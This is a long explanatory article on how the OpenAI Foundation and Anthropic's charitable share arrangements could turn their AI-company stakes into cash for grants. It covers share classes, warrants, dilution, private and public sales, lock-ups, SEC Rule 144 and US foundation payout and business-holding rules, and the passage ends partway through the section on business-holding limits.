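# Can charitable foundations that own AI company shares spend their wealth for public benefit?

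## What the foundations own and how they came to own it

The OpenAI Foundation is a US nonprofit organisation that controls OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Nearly everything the Foundation owns is a stake in that company. At the end of 2025 the stake was worth about $167 billion, made up of $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to receive more shares. That year the Foundation granted about $41 million to more than 200 organisations, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). Anthropic, a rival company that makes the Claude models, has also committed shares to public benefit, though it has no parent charity.

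Some charities built their fortunes on the shares of a single company long before AI companies existed, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark, Wellcome in Britain and the Hershey Trust in the United States. A foundation has to turn its shares into money before it can fund things like researchers' salaries, and then it has to find a good use for the money. The company's interests can conflict with the public's at both steps, because the foundation's wealth depends on the company's share price.

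The usual measure of a charity's spending is its payout rate, a year's charitable spending divided by the value of its assets. The OpenAI Foundation's rate for 2025 was about 0.025%, or 25 cents for every $1,000. That figure is somewhat misleading because the Foundation received its present shares only at the end of October that year. Its grantmaking has also sped up. *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the Foundation approved $1 billion in grants over eight months of 2026 and paid out several hundred million. It ranks the Foundation as the largest US charity by assets, ahead of Harvard and the Gates Foundation. The $1 billion is about 0.6% of the Foundation's $167 billion in assets.

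### Shares, votes and dividends

An endowment is the pool of assets a charity holds to fund its work over time. Most large endowments hold shares in many companies, along with bonds and property, so that no single failure can ruin the charity. A concentrated endowment consists mostly of one company's shares. If that company is unlisted, the endowment is usually also illiquid, meaning the charity cannot sell much of it quickly without accepting a large discount.

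A share is a unit of ownership in a company, and it normally gives its holder a claim on part of the company's value. The holder can collect on that claim by selling the share or through dividends, which are cash payments a company makes to its shareholders. Fast-growing technology companies seldom pay dividends. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses them under the heading "There Will Be No Dividends" in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the document that Anthropic had to file before selling shares to the public. A charity that holds shares that pay no dividends has to sell some of them to get cash.

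The second thing a share can give its owner is a vote, above all in electing the directors, who oversee the company and choose its chief executive. A company can separate the vote from the money by issuing several classes of share, as both OpenAI and Anthropic have done. Both have a "Class N", but the two are nearly opposite. OpenAI's Class N stock belongs to the Foundation and carries the power to appoint directors, while Anthropic's Class N shares carry a full claim on profits and no general vote.

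A holder's percentage can also shrink without any sale, when the company issues new shares to other people. This is called dilution. If OpenAI increased its share count by 10% this way, a 26% stake would fall to about 23.6%.

Both companies are public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose charters oblige them to pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people in all areas, benefits all of humanity. Anthropic's is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors must weigh the purpose when they make decisions, but it doesn't oblige the company to give money away. As Anthropic pointed out in 2023, only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so the public cannot hold them to the purpose. Whether anyone does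 therefore depends largely on which stockholders have the votes.

### How OpenAI's nonprofit came to hold 26%

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with no shares. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary, which the nonprofit controlled, to raise money for research. Investors in the subsidiary could earn profits up to a cap, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit might therefore receive little even if the company became very successful, but it would receive most of the earnings if the company became the most valuable in history.

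That arrangement was awkward for OpenAI, which needed to raise enormous sums from investors who wanted ordinary shares, and in December 2024 the company proposed replacing it. According to a comparison of that proposal with the final deal by the critics' campaign Not For Private Gain, the 2024 plan would have left the nonprofit with roughly 9 to 19% of the company's value, based on the rumoured figure of $30 billion, and no claim on profits above the cap. OpenAI then negotiated for nearly a year with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who set conditions that strongly affect what the Foundation may do.

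OpenAI completed the recapitalisation on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation, the business became OpenAI Group PBC, and the Foundation received 26% of it, then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft, the largest outside investor, held 27%, worth about $135 billion (Fortune, 2025). Current and former employees and other investors hold the remaining 47%. All shareholders now own the same kind of stock, and the caps on investors' returns are gone.

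Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that 26% was far below a fair price for what the nonprofit gave up, because it had previously held the bulk of the profit interests in a company worth well over $500 billion. According to *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, from the AI newsletter Transformer, he estimated that a transaction at fair market value would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares. OpenAI responds that independent financial advisers counselled the board, which approved the terms unanimously, and that the Foundation also received a warrant, a right to more shares later if the share price rises far enough.

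The disagreement is mostly about how likely the extreme outcomes are. A claim on profits above a cap is worth little if OpenAI is likely to become another large software company, but a great deal if there is a real chance that AGI will earn trillions. The warrant gives the Foundation back some of that upside, and its year-end valuation allows a rough check of how much. If the Foundation's $140.2 billion in shares was still 26% of the company, then the shares and warrant together were worth about 31%. That is closer to Mowshowitz's estimate but still far from it. The calculation also depends on the odds the valuers gave to very large gains, which is the point in dispute.

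### The Foundation's three interests

The 26% stake is the simplest part. It consists of ordinary shares, which rise and fall in value with everyone else's and can be diluted when the company issues new ones.

The Foundation's control comes from its Class N stock. OpenAI states in *Our structure* that the Foundation alone holds special voting and governance rights, which let it appoint every member of OpenAI Group's board and replace directors at any time. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on that board, so they are largely responsible for overseeing themselves.

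The warrant is harder to value. OpenAI describes a single test after 15 years, in late 2040. If OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold by then, the Foundation will receive what OpenAI calls "significant additional equity", and the higher the price, the more shares it will get. Otherwise it will get none. The recapitalisation valued the whole company at about $500 billion, so a tenfold rise in the share price would value it at about $5 trillion, or more if it had issued new shares.

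The number of shares can grow with the price because of how companies commonly settle warrants. If the price at expiry is $20, a right to buy 100 shares at $10 each is worth $1,000, and the company can settle it by handing over 50 shares. If the price is $40, the right is worth $3,000 and the holder gets 75 shares. OpenAI's description fits this pattern, but it does not give the number of shares that the warrant covers, so outsiders cannot work out what the Foundation would receive at any given price.

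About a sixth of the Foundation's reported wealth is a warrant that depends on a test 14 years away. The Foundation cannot use that part to fund grants before 2040 unless it can find a buyer for the warrant.

### Selling shares without losing control

The OpenAI Foundation's power to appoint directors comes from its Class N stock and does not depend on how many ordinary shares it owns. It could sell nearly all of its 26% stake and still choose the whole board of OpenAI Group. It would give up future gains on the shares it sold, and it might lose some weight in votes on other matters, such as a merger, if those votes go with the ordinary shares. Keeping control of the company is therefore a much weaker reason for the Foundation to hold its shares than it would be for a foundation whose control depended on them.

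OpenAI's public description of the structure mentions no limit on such sales, including any minimum holding, period during which the Foundation must keep its shares, or requirement that the company or Microsoft consent. This is only moderate evidence that the Foundation is free to sell, because the description is a summary and private companies often restrict share transfers in bylaws or shareholder agreements that they seldom publish. OpenAI's commitments to the two attorneys general could also affect whether the Foundation can sell. We can conclude only that the published structure allows the Foundation to sell shares and keep control. Whether it could find buyers for so many shares is a separate question.

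When the recapitalisation closed, OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor (2025), announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that the OpenAI Foundation would begin with a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and to "AI resilience", meaning technical protection against the risks of AI. He gave no timetable. At the year-end valuation, the Foundation would have to sell about 18% of its shares to raise that sum, unless it borrowed or somebody else supplied the cash.

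### Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic has no parent charity. Its founders set it up as a public benefit corporation with outside investors and pledged most of their own shares to charity at the start. The company has since added other ways for its shares to reach good causes. Some of these commitments are much firmer than others. One test is whether the shares now belong to someone the giver can no longer instruct, which is when a gift of shares is complete. The OpenAI Foundation's shares meet this test as far as legal ownership goes, because the foundation owns them, but most of Anthropic's arrangements do not yet meet it.

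The newest of these foundations is the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic announced it on 18 October 2026 in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), committing 5% of its shares "subject to stockholder approval". Eight days later, the company filed for its stock market listing with its *Form S-1* (2026). The explainer site Token Runner compared the two documents in *Five Percent, If* (2026) and found that the filing described the transfer as already done. Anthropic had contributed 846,840,960 Class N shares, or 5% of its fully diluted total, which counts every option and other right to shares. The filing doesn't mention a stockholder vote. The Fund therefore already has its shares, though people still speak of it as a plan.

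The Fund is a limited liability company (LLC) wholly owned by Anthropic. Anthropic chose this form over a registered charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving, such as large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to groups of people, perhaps including workers who lose out to AI. The LLC is also not subject to the rules that US law imposes on charities, including any duty to pay out a minimum each year.

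Anthropic's own board decides what the Fund gives and to whom until it approves another form of governance, which the company has promised to describe in the coming months. Anthropic has also reserved the power to donate, transfer or sell the shares. The shares are legally outstanding, but Anthropic does not count them as outstanding in its accounts while its own subsidiary holds them. The other stockholders will be diluted when the shares pass to outsiders. Class N shares generally turn into voting Class A shares at that point, so buyers would get votes that the Fund never had.

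The board may add up to 2% more of the company's shares to the Fund each time the share price climbs 50% above the previous milestone, starting from the price at the stock market listing. The share must have closed above the threshold on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days, and its average price over the ten days before the board issues the new shares must also be above it. The listing price was $83, so the first milestone is $124.50 and the next two are near $187 and $280. Reaching all three could bring the Fund to roughly 11% of the company. These milestones are much closer than those in OpenAI's warrant, and the arithmetic is public. However, Anthropic's board can choose to add nothing even if the price passes every milestone, whereas the OpenAI Foundation has a contractual right to its extra shares.

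The announcement also says that no shares in the Fund will pay for lobbying or political giving, a restriction that is not in the S-1.

### The founders' pledge and the employees' gifts

Anthropic's seven co-founders have each pledged to give 80% of their personal shares to philanthropic causes. The pledges were worth about $112 billion at the listing price, more than the Fund, but they are the least binding commitment of all. In its S-1, Anthropic calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent (Nicole Canelakes, *'Voluntary, revocable'*, 2026). They have no legal force. The founders still own the shares and have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients of the gifts.

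The founders would lose little power by keeping a pledge like this. They jointly own a company, the Founder LLC, which holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the general stockholder vote and no claim on profits. A founder remains a member by keeping 2% of the ordinary shares they held at the listing. A founder could therefore give away 98% and still help decide how to vote the controlling share, as Tatiana Sataua (2026) worked out in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*. Like the OpenAI Foundation, the founders have little reason to hold on to shares for fear of losing control.

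The employee programme is further along. About half of Anthropic's staff have pledged some of their shares to charity, and the company matches their gifts with its own Class N shares. According to Canelakes, it gives three shares for each one donated by longer-serving employees and one for each donated by newer staff. The programme cost $541 million in 2025, about 4% of Anthropic's operating expenses. Some of the giving runs through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a public charity. Donors permanently give up the assets they put in, take the tax deduction at once and recommend grants later. Shares in such an account meet the test of a completed gift, even if years pass before a working charity receives any money. But many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so they still hold a large part of what they have pledged.

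Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and early Anthropic investor, and Cari Tuna moved their large Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (AsiaOne, 2026). The two, who together fund the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, have not disclosed which nonprofit.

Anthropic says that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good, counting the Fund, the founders' pledges and the employee programme together. It has not published a breakdown, but part of one can be calculated. The founders hold about 1.69 billion shares, and the 80% they have pledged is about 8% of the fully diluted total. So around two fifths of the 20% depends on pledges that the seven founders are free to withdraw. Another quarter is held by a subsidiary the company controls. The rest, about 7% of the company's shares,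 must come from employees and the company's match.

### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust controls

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, like the OpenAI Foundation, exists to hold a company to its mission and appoints directors, but it has no endowment and no shares it could sell to fund grants. It holds Class T stock, which has no claim on profits but lets it elect a majority of Anthropic's board, four of seven directors according to Nicholas Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. The Trust has room for five trustees, who choose their own successors. Four, including the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, were in place at the time of the listing.

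The trustees' influence over Anthropic's charitable money is indirect. The board currently decides what the Public Benefit Fund does, and the Trust elects most of the board, so trustees who cared about the Fund could choose directors who cared about it too. Outsiders can't easily judge how secure that influence is because the trust agreement, as the pseudonymous writer loops noted in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), is not public. Anthropic said in 2023 that large enough supermajorities of stockholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and Mowshowitz reads the S-1 to mean that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. If that is right, the people who pledged most of Anthropic's promised giving could together override the body that elects most of the Fund's overseers.

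## How shares in an AI company become cash

The OpenAI Foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended the year with $167 billion in OpenAI shares and share rights. On 1 December 2026, The New York Times reported both figures from a tax filing, in an article excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Until OpenAI's shares trade on a stock market, nearly every way of turning them into cash requires the company's agreement.

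### What the stake is worth today

OpenAI's shares don't trade on an exchange, so they have no daily price. The Foundation's shares, like everyone else's, are valued at the price investors paid in the company's latest sale of shares. In March 2026 investors put in $122 billion for about a seventh of OpenAI, which valued the whole company at $852 billion.

If the whole $122 billion paid for new shares, the Foundation's 26% shrank like this:

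26% × (1 − 122/852) ≈ 22.3%

The Foundation's 22.3% stake is worth about $190 billion at the March valuation. Its earlier 26% stake was worth about the same just before the new cash came in, when OpenAI was worth $730 billion. Dilution makes a holder poorer only when the company issues shares for less than they are worth, for example as pay for staff.

OpenAI pays its staff partly in shares, so the percentage is probably a little below 22.3%. It would be higher if some of the $122 billion had only been promised by then, or if part of it bought existing shares. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) put the stake at close to $200 billion, which fits the March figures. Each $100 billion change in OpenAI's valuation now changes the Foundation's wealth by about $22 billion. The Times expected the stake to have grown during 2026 as OpenAI's valuation rose. But according to EconoTimes, the company's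 annualised revenue has since stalled at about $50 billion, and the next buyers may not pay more than the last ones.

OpenAI's proposal that AI companies each give the US government a 5% stake could dilute the Foundation much more unfairly. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI has not clarified where its own 5% would come from. If OpenAI issued new shares, all shareholders' stakes would shrink by the same proportion, and the Foundation would lose about $9.5 billion. If the Foundation supplied the whole 5%, it would lose about $43 billion and the other shareholders would lose nothing.

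### Cash without a sale

A dividend needs only the approval of OpenAI Group's board, which the Foundation appoints. But a company must pay the same dividend on every ordinary share. For the Foundation to receive $1 billion, OpenAI would have to pay out about $4.5 billion, with the other $3.5 billion going to Microsoft, employees and other investors. A company that has just raised $122 billion to spend on computing is very unlikely to pay billions to its shareholders. Some older foundations do get their income from dividends, but their companies earn large and steady profits.

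A donation from the company would be much cheaper, because OpenAI's board could give the Foundation $1 billion in cash without paying anyone else. The other shareholders would bear about 78 cents of each dollar, and some might object, though the directors of a PBC may weigh its public purpose against their interests. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware already require it to provide the Foundation with staff and resources at no cost, under a contract that it has not published. There is no fixed limit on what a company can donate, but every donation leaves it less money for its own spending. A foundation that relied on donations would also have to ask the company for more money each year, which is awkward for a body that is supposed to oversee it.

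The Foundation could also borrow against its shares. It would need a willing lender, and probably the company's consent to pledge the shares. Lenders advance only part of the value of such shares, because they would struggle to sell them if the borrower failed to repay. There is no public interest rate for this kind of loan, but one recent deal gives a rough idea of what lenders to AI companies charge. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the chip company Broadcom has offered to finance Anthropic's chip rent at 9%, with the interest compounding instead of falling due in cash. At that rate, a $1 billion loan would grow to about $1.54 billion in five years. Borrowing makes sense if the Foundation expects its shares to grow faster than the debt. But it also makes a concentrated endowment riskier, because if the shares fall, the Foundation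 may have to sell some at a low price to repay the lender.

### Selling while the company is private

The Foundation could sell shares privately, but private companies usually reserve the right to block such sales. Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies, will not arrange a sale without the company's explicit approval. Before its listing, Anthropic warned investors against transfers that it had not approved. In August 2025, before the recapitalisation, OpenAI similarly warned that its equity could not be transferred without its written consent.

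The attorneys general look like a smaller obstacle. Not For Private Gain lists OpenAI's commitments to them, which require the Foundation to give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a reduction in the rights of its Class N stock. The list contains no notice rule for selling ordinary shares. This strengthens the case that the Foundation may sell shares without giving up control, and leaves OpenAI's own consent as the main hurdle.

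The nearest comparison for how much a private sale could raise is a sale by Anthropic. On the day its public offering closed, the company also sold $26 billion of Class N shares privately to seven technology companies, including Google, Nvidia and Microsoft, at the $83 a share that the public paid (Anthropic 2026). But Zinner shows that $12.5 billion of this counted towards financing that Google and the chipmaker AMD had already promised. The sale therefore raised about $13.5 billion in new money, from some of the richest companies in the world, several of which sell Anthropic chips or computing capacity.

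Investors would have less reason to pay full price for the Foundation's shares, since OpenAI would not get the money. A 10% discount on a $10 billion sale would cost the Foundation $1 billion, as much as it approved in grants over eight months of 2026. The Foundation would also be selling to the same investors as OpenAI, so when the company is raising money, it has a motive to make the Foundation wait.

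In a tender offer, the company solves part of this problem by organising the sale. It sets the price and the amount, decides which holders may take part, and brings in the buyers. OpenAI's current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares this way in October 2025, at a valuation of $500 billion. The company had authorised up to $10.3 billion. A tender offer of that size could fund several years of the Foundation's grants at their present pace, and the Foundation would avoid much of the discount. However, employees rely on these sales to turn their share-based pay into cash, and they could sell less if the Foundation took part and demand was limited.

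A buyback is simpler because the company itself buys the shares, so the Foundation would not need to find an outside investor. At the March valuation, $5 billion would buy about 0.6% of OpenAI. The purchase would leave OpenAI with $5 billion less for computing. Setting a fair price would also be difficult, because most of the Foundation's directors are directors of the company too and would be on both sides of the negotiation. The higher the price, the more the Foundation would gain at the expense of the remaining shareholders.

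### Giving the shares to grantees

Instead of selling shares, the Foundation could give them directly to the organisations it supports. While OpenAI is private, this would probably need the company's consent too, and it would leave the grantee to find a buyer with less bargaining power and expertise than the Foundation has. A large university could hold the shares for years, but a small charity with a payroll to meet would have to sell sooner, and their value might halve before it found a buyer.

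Some charities already hold shares in AI companies. Rijo found that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, votes the Anthropic shares of two charities. A charity can therefore receive the value of donated shares while someone else keeps the voting power.

Individual donors can save a lot of tax by giving shares instead of selling them and giving the cash. A US employee who sells shares pays federal tax of up to 23.8% on a long-term gain, plus any state tax, while a charity that receives the same shares can generally sell them without paying tax on the gain. This matters less for the OpenAI Foundation, which is itself a charity, but it is why Anthropic's employees give shares rather than cash.

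### How the Foundation paid for its 2026 grants

The Foundation has paid out several hundred million dollars in 2026, as 凤凰网 reported. That money cannot have come from the $14 million in cash it had at the start of 2025, which was less than even its 2025 grants of $41 million. The tax filing ends on 31 December 2025, so it doesn't show where the 2026 money came from or whether the Foundation sold shares to raise it.

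Several of the routes above could have supplied that much. A donation of a few hundred million dollars would be small for a company that had just raised $122 billion. A sale of the same size would take only about 0.2% of the Foundation's shares and could have been made through a modest tender offer. Which route it was matters because selling shares shows that a foundation can turn them into cash, while relying on donations from the company leaves that untested.

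The Foundation's next tax return should settle the question. US charities report the proceeds of any sale of securities on Form 990, their annual return. A separate schedule covers dealings with related organisations, including gifts, loans, dividends and sales of assets. With the usual extension, the Foundation has until November 2027 to file its return for 2026.

### Lock-ups and the limits on controlling holders

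Once a company is listed on a stock market, its shareholders can sell to the thousands of investors who trade there every day instead of having to find a private buyer. A listing needs approval from the company's board, banks willing to sell the shares and clearance from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Existing shareholders cannot sell at once, because the banks ask them to sign a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set period, customarily 180 days. The lock-up is meant to prevent a large sale of existing shares from pushing down the price just after new investors have bought.

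When the lock-up ends, a second limit applies to anyone who controls the company. US law requires a seller to register shares with the SEC before offering them to the public, unless an exemption applies. Ordinary investors have an exemption, but a person with control over the company does not get it automatically, because regulators worry that an insider could unload shares on buyers who know less. The SEC's Rule 144 gives these holders a safe way to sell without registering. The company must publish up-to-date information, and the seller must use ordinary market transactions, notify the SEC of larger sales, and not sell too much at once.

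In any three months, a controlling holder may sell up to 1% of the outstanding shares of that class or the average weekly trading volume over the previous four weeks, whichever is larger. The OpenAI Foundation would almost certainly count as a controlling holder under the rule even if it sold most of its ordinary shares, because it appoints the whole board of OpenAI Group.

If OpenAI listed at $852 billion with a single class of ordinary shares, 1% of the company would be worth $8.5 billion. Selling that much each quarter would bring in about $34 billion a year. At that rate, the Foundation would need about nine months to raise the $25 billion it has committed to health and AI resilience, and five to six years to sell its whole stake. The quarterly limit would be higher if more than 1% of the company changed hands in a typical week.

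The Foundation could sell faster if OpenAI registered the Foundation's shares for a public sale, which Rule 144 does not cap. That would require OpenAI's help and bank fees. The 1% figure is roughly what the Foundation could sell without OpenAI's help, and it is more than thirty times the $1 billion in grants the Foundation approved over eight months. After a listing and a lock-up, needing the company's consent would no longer be a good explanation for low spending.

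The remaining legal constraint is the ban on trading with inside information. Directors who sit on both boards may know about a new model or a bad quarter before the public does, and the Foundation could break the law by trading on that knowledge. Shareholders in this position usually set a selling schedule when they have no such information and let a broker carry it out.

### What a large sale does to the price

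Selling a lot of shares lowers their price, because the seller has to attract buyers who did not want them at the old price. Traders often estimate the effect with a square-root formula:

price fall ≈ typical daily price move × √(amount sold ÷ usual daily trading)

If investors trade $5 billion of OpenAI shares a day, the quarterly sale of $8.5 billion equals 1.7 days of trading. If the share price also typically moves by 3% a day, the sale would lower it by about 3% times the square root of 1.7, or 3.9%. The first shares sell near the old price, so the Foundation's average loss would be about two thirds of that fall, or 2.6%, which is roughly $220 million.

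Because of the square root, selling four times as many shares only doubles the fall in price, but that larger fall applies to four times as many shares. If the Foundation sold a whole year's $34 billion in one continuous burst, it would lose about $1.8 billion, which is only about 5% of the proceeds. That is twice the cost of four quarterly sales, provided that the price recovered between them.

The formula is a rule of thumb that works best for sales that are small compared with normal trading. It also leaves out what buyers might infer from the sale. Investors would want to know why a holder whose directors sit on OpenAI's board was selling, and they might mark the price down further until they had an answer. An announced schedule would help, since an expected sale gives investors little new information.

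A 3.9% drop in the share price would also take about $7 billion off the $181 billion of shares the Foundation keeps, at least until the price recovered. That is more than thirty times the loss on the sale itself. The $7 billion loss would be only on paper, but trustees who judge their success by the size of the endowment may feel it more than the trading cost.

### Anthropic's listing as a test

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026. The company and a few existing holders sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. Anthropic received $91.6 billion of the proceeds. Existing holders sold only 23.6 million shares, about 2% of the offering, for roughly $2 billion. Even that was unusual, because existing holders sold nothing in this year's listings of the rocket company SpaceX and the AI chipmaker Cerebras, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly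 unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*. A listing mainly brings cash to the company, so a charity that owns shares may receive very little on the listing day.

Anthropic's lock-up lets holders sell in stages rather than all on one date, and MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) sets out the schedule from the prospectus. The first release covered employees, former employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than the founders. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reported before the listing that this group could sell up to 10% of its locked shares on the first day of trading.

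| Earliest date of sale | Shares released (at most) | Value at $83 a share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 November 2026 | 315 million | $26 billion |
| 15 December 2026 | 303 million | $25 billion |
| 5 January 2027 | 303 million | $25 billion |
| 19 January 2027 | 353 million | $29 billion |
| 2 February 2027 | 353 million | $29 billion |
| Shortly after the results for 2026 | 1.7 billion | $141 billion |

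More shares will be released over the next year. The lock-ups cover about 15.5 billion shares, counting options and other rights, which is nearly fourteen times as many as the company sold to the public. Holders might keep most of them, but any charity that plans to sell Anthropic shares in 2027 will be selling alongside thousands of employees and some very large investors.

The shares opened at $111.50, valuing the company at about $1.5 trillion, and closed the next day at about $88, valuing it at less than $1.2 trillion. Investors traded 857 million shares on the first day. First-day prices are often erratic, and nobody outside the company yet knows how many insiders sold, so it would be wrong to attribute the fall to their sales. The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund's 847 million shares were worth $94 billion at the opening price and $75 billion at the next day's close.

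The Fund can turn its shares into cash more easily than the OpenAI Foundation can. A public market now exists, and the Fund's lack of votes should not deter buyers, since they would receive voting shares. The Fund may still have to wait, because a newly listed company usually promises its banks not to sell more of its own stock for some months, and that promise would probably cover a subsidiary's shares. Anthropic could instead pay for early grants from its own cash. It expects to net about $117 billion from the two November sales. However, according to Zinner, about $71 billion of its contractual commitments, nearly all for computing, fall due in the twelve months after September 2026.

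Like a controlling holder, Anthropic's founders face limits on how quickly they can sell. Their pledges cover about 1.35 billion shares. Anthropic has about 7.7 billion Class A shares, so Rule 144's 1% limit would be 77 million shares per quarter, worth $6.4 billion at the listing price. If the rule counted the seven founders as one seller, they would need more than four years to sell everything they have pledged. They could probably sell faster, because the rule may allow more sales based on weekly trading volume. The founders could also give shares to a charity that has no control over the company. The charity's sales would count towards the founders' limit only for a period after the gift.

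Shares can lose value while their holders wait to sell. Cerebras shares fell sharply in the six months after their listing, and The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees* describes the fall as bad news for employees who kept their shares. It would also be bad news for a charity waiting for those employees' gifts.

### How a matched gift reaches a charity, and who pays

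Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees held a reported $232 billion of its shares at the listing (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). Some of that will reach charities through the company's matching programme. Suppose a longer-serving employee gives 100 shares, worth $8,300 at the listing price, to a donor-advised fund such as Daffy, which AsiaOne names as one of Anthropic's partners. The company adds 300 Class N shares, worth $24,900. The fund now owns 400 shares worth $33,200 and can sell them once any restrictions end. When the employee recommends a grant, the fund sends cash to a working charity.

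Anthropic makes the match in shares rather than cash. It records their value as an expense, which lowers its reported profit, and the match dilutes other shareholders. The Information's *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* describes this as both a cost to investors and a sign of the wealth about to reach nonprofits. The eventual bill could be far larger than the $541 million recorded for 2025. Employees and the match must together supply about 7% of the company, worth roughly $98 billion at $83 a share. The match would supply about $49 billion of that if the company matched every gift one for one, and about $74 billion at three for one. Anthropic may already have recorded some of this expense in its 2026 accounts, and the total will change with the share price.

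The rise in the share price increases the reported expense of the match but not the number of shares the company gives up, so investors who look only at that expense may overestimate what the match costs them. They lose a share of future profits, at most about 5% on these figures, and the company disclosed the programme in its prospectus before they bought.

Money should reach charities slowly at first, since many employees must wait until spring to sell their shares. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the value of the leading US AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving, AsiaOne reports. The stock market is probably large enough to absorb that much selling in a normal year. It is harder to predict whether the price will hold up when lock-ups end.

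### When OpenAI might list

OpenAI is also preparing to list on the stock market. In September, Not For Private Gain cited reports that the company planned to do so in 2027 or sooner, and The Standard described the two companies as racing each other to market. The critics want OpenAI to confirm that the listing will preserve the Foundation's Class N powers and the contractual rights of its Safety and Security Committee, the board committee that can halt a model release. OpenAI needs the Foundation's written approval to create any new class of shares that elects directors, or to change its charter in a way that harms the Class N holder. The Foundation can therefore make keeping control a condition of the listing.

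The Foundation could also negotiate to sell some of its own shares in OpenAI's public offering. If OpenAI sold as much stock as Anthropic did, about $93.5 billion, and the Foundation supplied a quarter of the shares, it would raise about $23 billion on the first day. That would cover nearly all of its $25 billion commitment without a lock-up, a Rule 144 limit or a search for private buyers. OpenAI would raise less for its own computing, because each share the Foundation sold would replace one the company could have sold. The directors who sit on both boards would largely make the decision.

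If the Foundation sold nothing in the offering, a mid-2027 listing with the customary 180-day lock-up would delay its first market sale until about the end of that year. The price it got would depend partly on Anthropic's listing. Before Anthropic listed, Jack Selby, who runs the venture firm Copper Sky, warned that a weak offering could hurt investors' view of AI shares, and that the end of Anthropic's lock-ups could add to a wider market fall. Those lock-ups will still be ending through much of 2027, when OpenAI may be looking for buyers.

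## What the law requires a foundation to spend or sell

If the OpenAI Foundation were a private foundation, US law would require it to spend about $8 billion a year on charity. But it is a public charity, and most public charities have no legal minimum. US tax law treats every charity as a private foundation unless it qualifies as a public charity, usually by showing that it gets its money from many donors. A typical private foundation got its money from one family or company, so it doesn't have many donors who could stop giving if it behaved badly. In 1969 Congress wrote stricter rules for private foundations, covering what they spend, how much of a business they own, whom they trade with and how they invest.

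### The 5% payout rule

Before 1970, the law only forbade charities to accumulate income unreasonably. That ban was vague and unenforceable, according to O'Reilly's *Minimum Distribution Requirements*, a chapter of a tax guide. A donor could take a tax deduction for a gift to a foundation that then spent almost nothing for decades. Congress replaced the ban with a minimum annual payout, which is now 5% of the value of the foundation's investments.

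The calculation starts with the average value of the foundation's assets. For listed shares and cash, the foundation works out a value for each month, adds up the twelve amounts and divides by twelve, as the Council on Foundations' *Calculating the Five Percent Payout* explains. It can value unlisted shares once a year. It leaves out property that it uses directly for charity, such as its offices. It also leaves out pledges it has not yet received and future interests in estates and trusts, according to the accountants Miranda and Brown. It then subtracts any debt it took on to buy investments, and a further 1.5% that the law treats as working cash. A foundation with average assets of $1 billion and no debt would have to spend:

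$1 billion × 98.5% × 5% = $49.25 million

The US tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), sets out two small adjustments to the required amount in *Tax on private foundation failure to distribute income*. The foundation deducts the tax on its investment income and adds back any past grants that recipients have repaid. Grants and the reasonable costs of making them count towards the total. The foundation has until the end of the following year to spend the money. If it misses that deadline, it owes a tax of 30% of the shortfall, and another 100% if it still does not pay out the money.

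The amount a foundation must spend depends on what its assets are worth, not on what they earn. Until 1982, a foundation had to spend its income or a set percentage of its assets, whichever was greater, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2013). Since then, the requirement has been based only on the percentage. A foundation whose shares pay no dividends must therefore spend as much as one that holds bonds of the same value.

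Congress made allowances for assets that are hard to sell. A foundation can reduce the value of a very large or unlisted block of shares by up to 10% if it could sell the block only at a discount. It can also give shares directly to other charities, and their market value counts as spending. A new foundation can pay out about half the usual total in cash over its first four full years, rising from 20% of the usual amount in the first year to 80% in the fourth. It must set aside the rest for specific projects and pay for them within five years.

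### The limit on owning a business

A private foundation may own no more than 20% of a company's voting stock, counting the stock held by its "disqualified persons", who include its large donors, its managers, their close relatives and the companies they control. According to the IRS's *Taxes on excess business holdings*, a foundation over the limit owes a tax of 10% of the value of the excess each year, and 200% if it has still not sold the excess by the end of the period the law allows.

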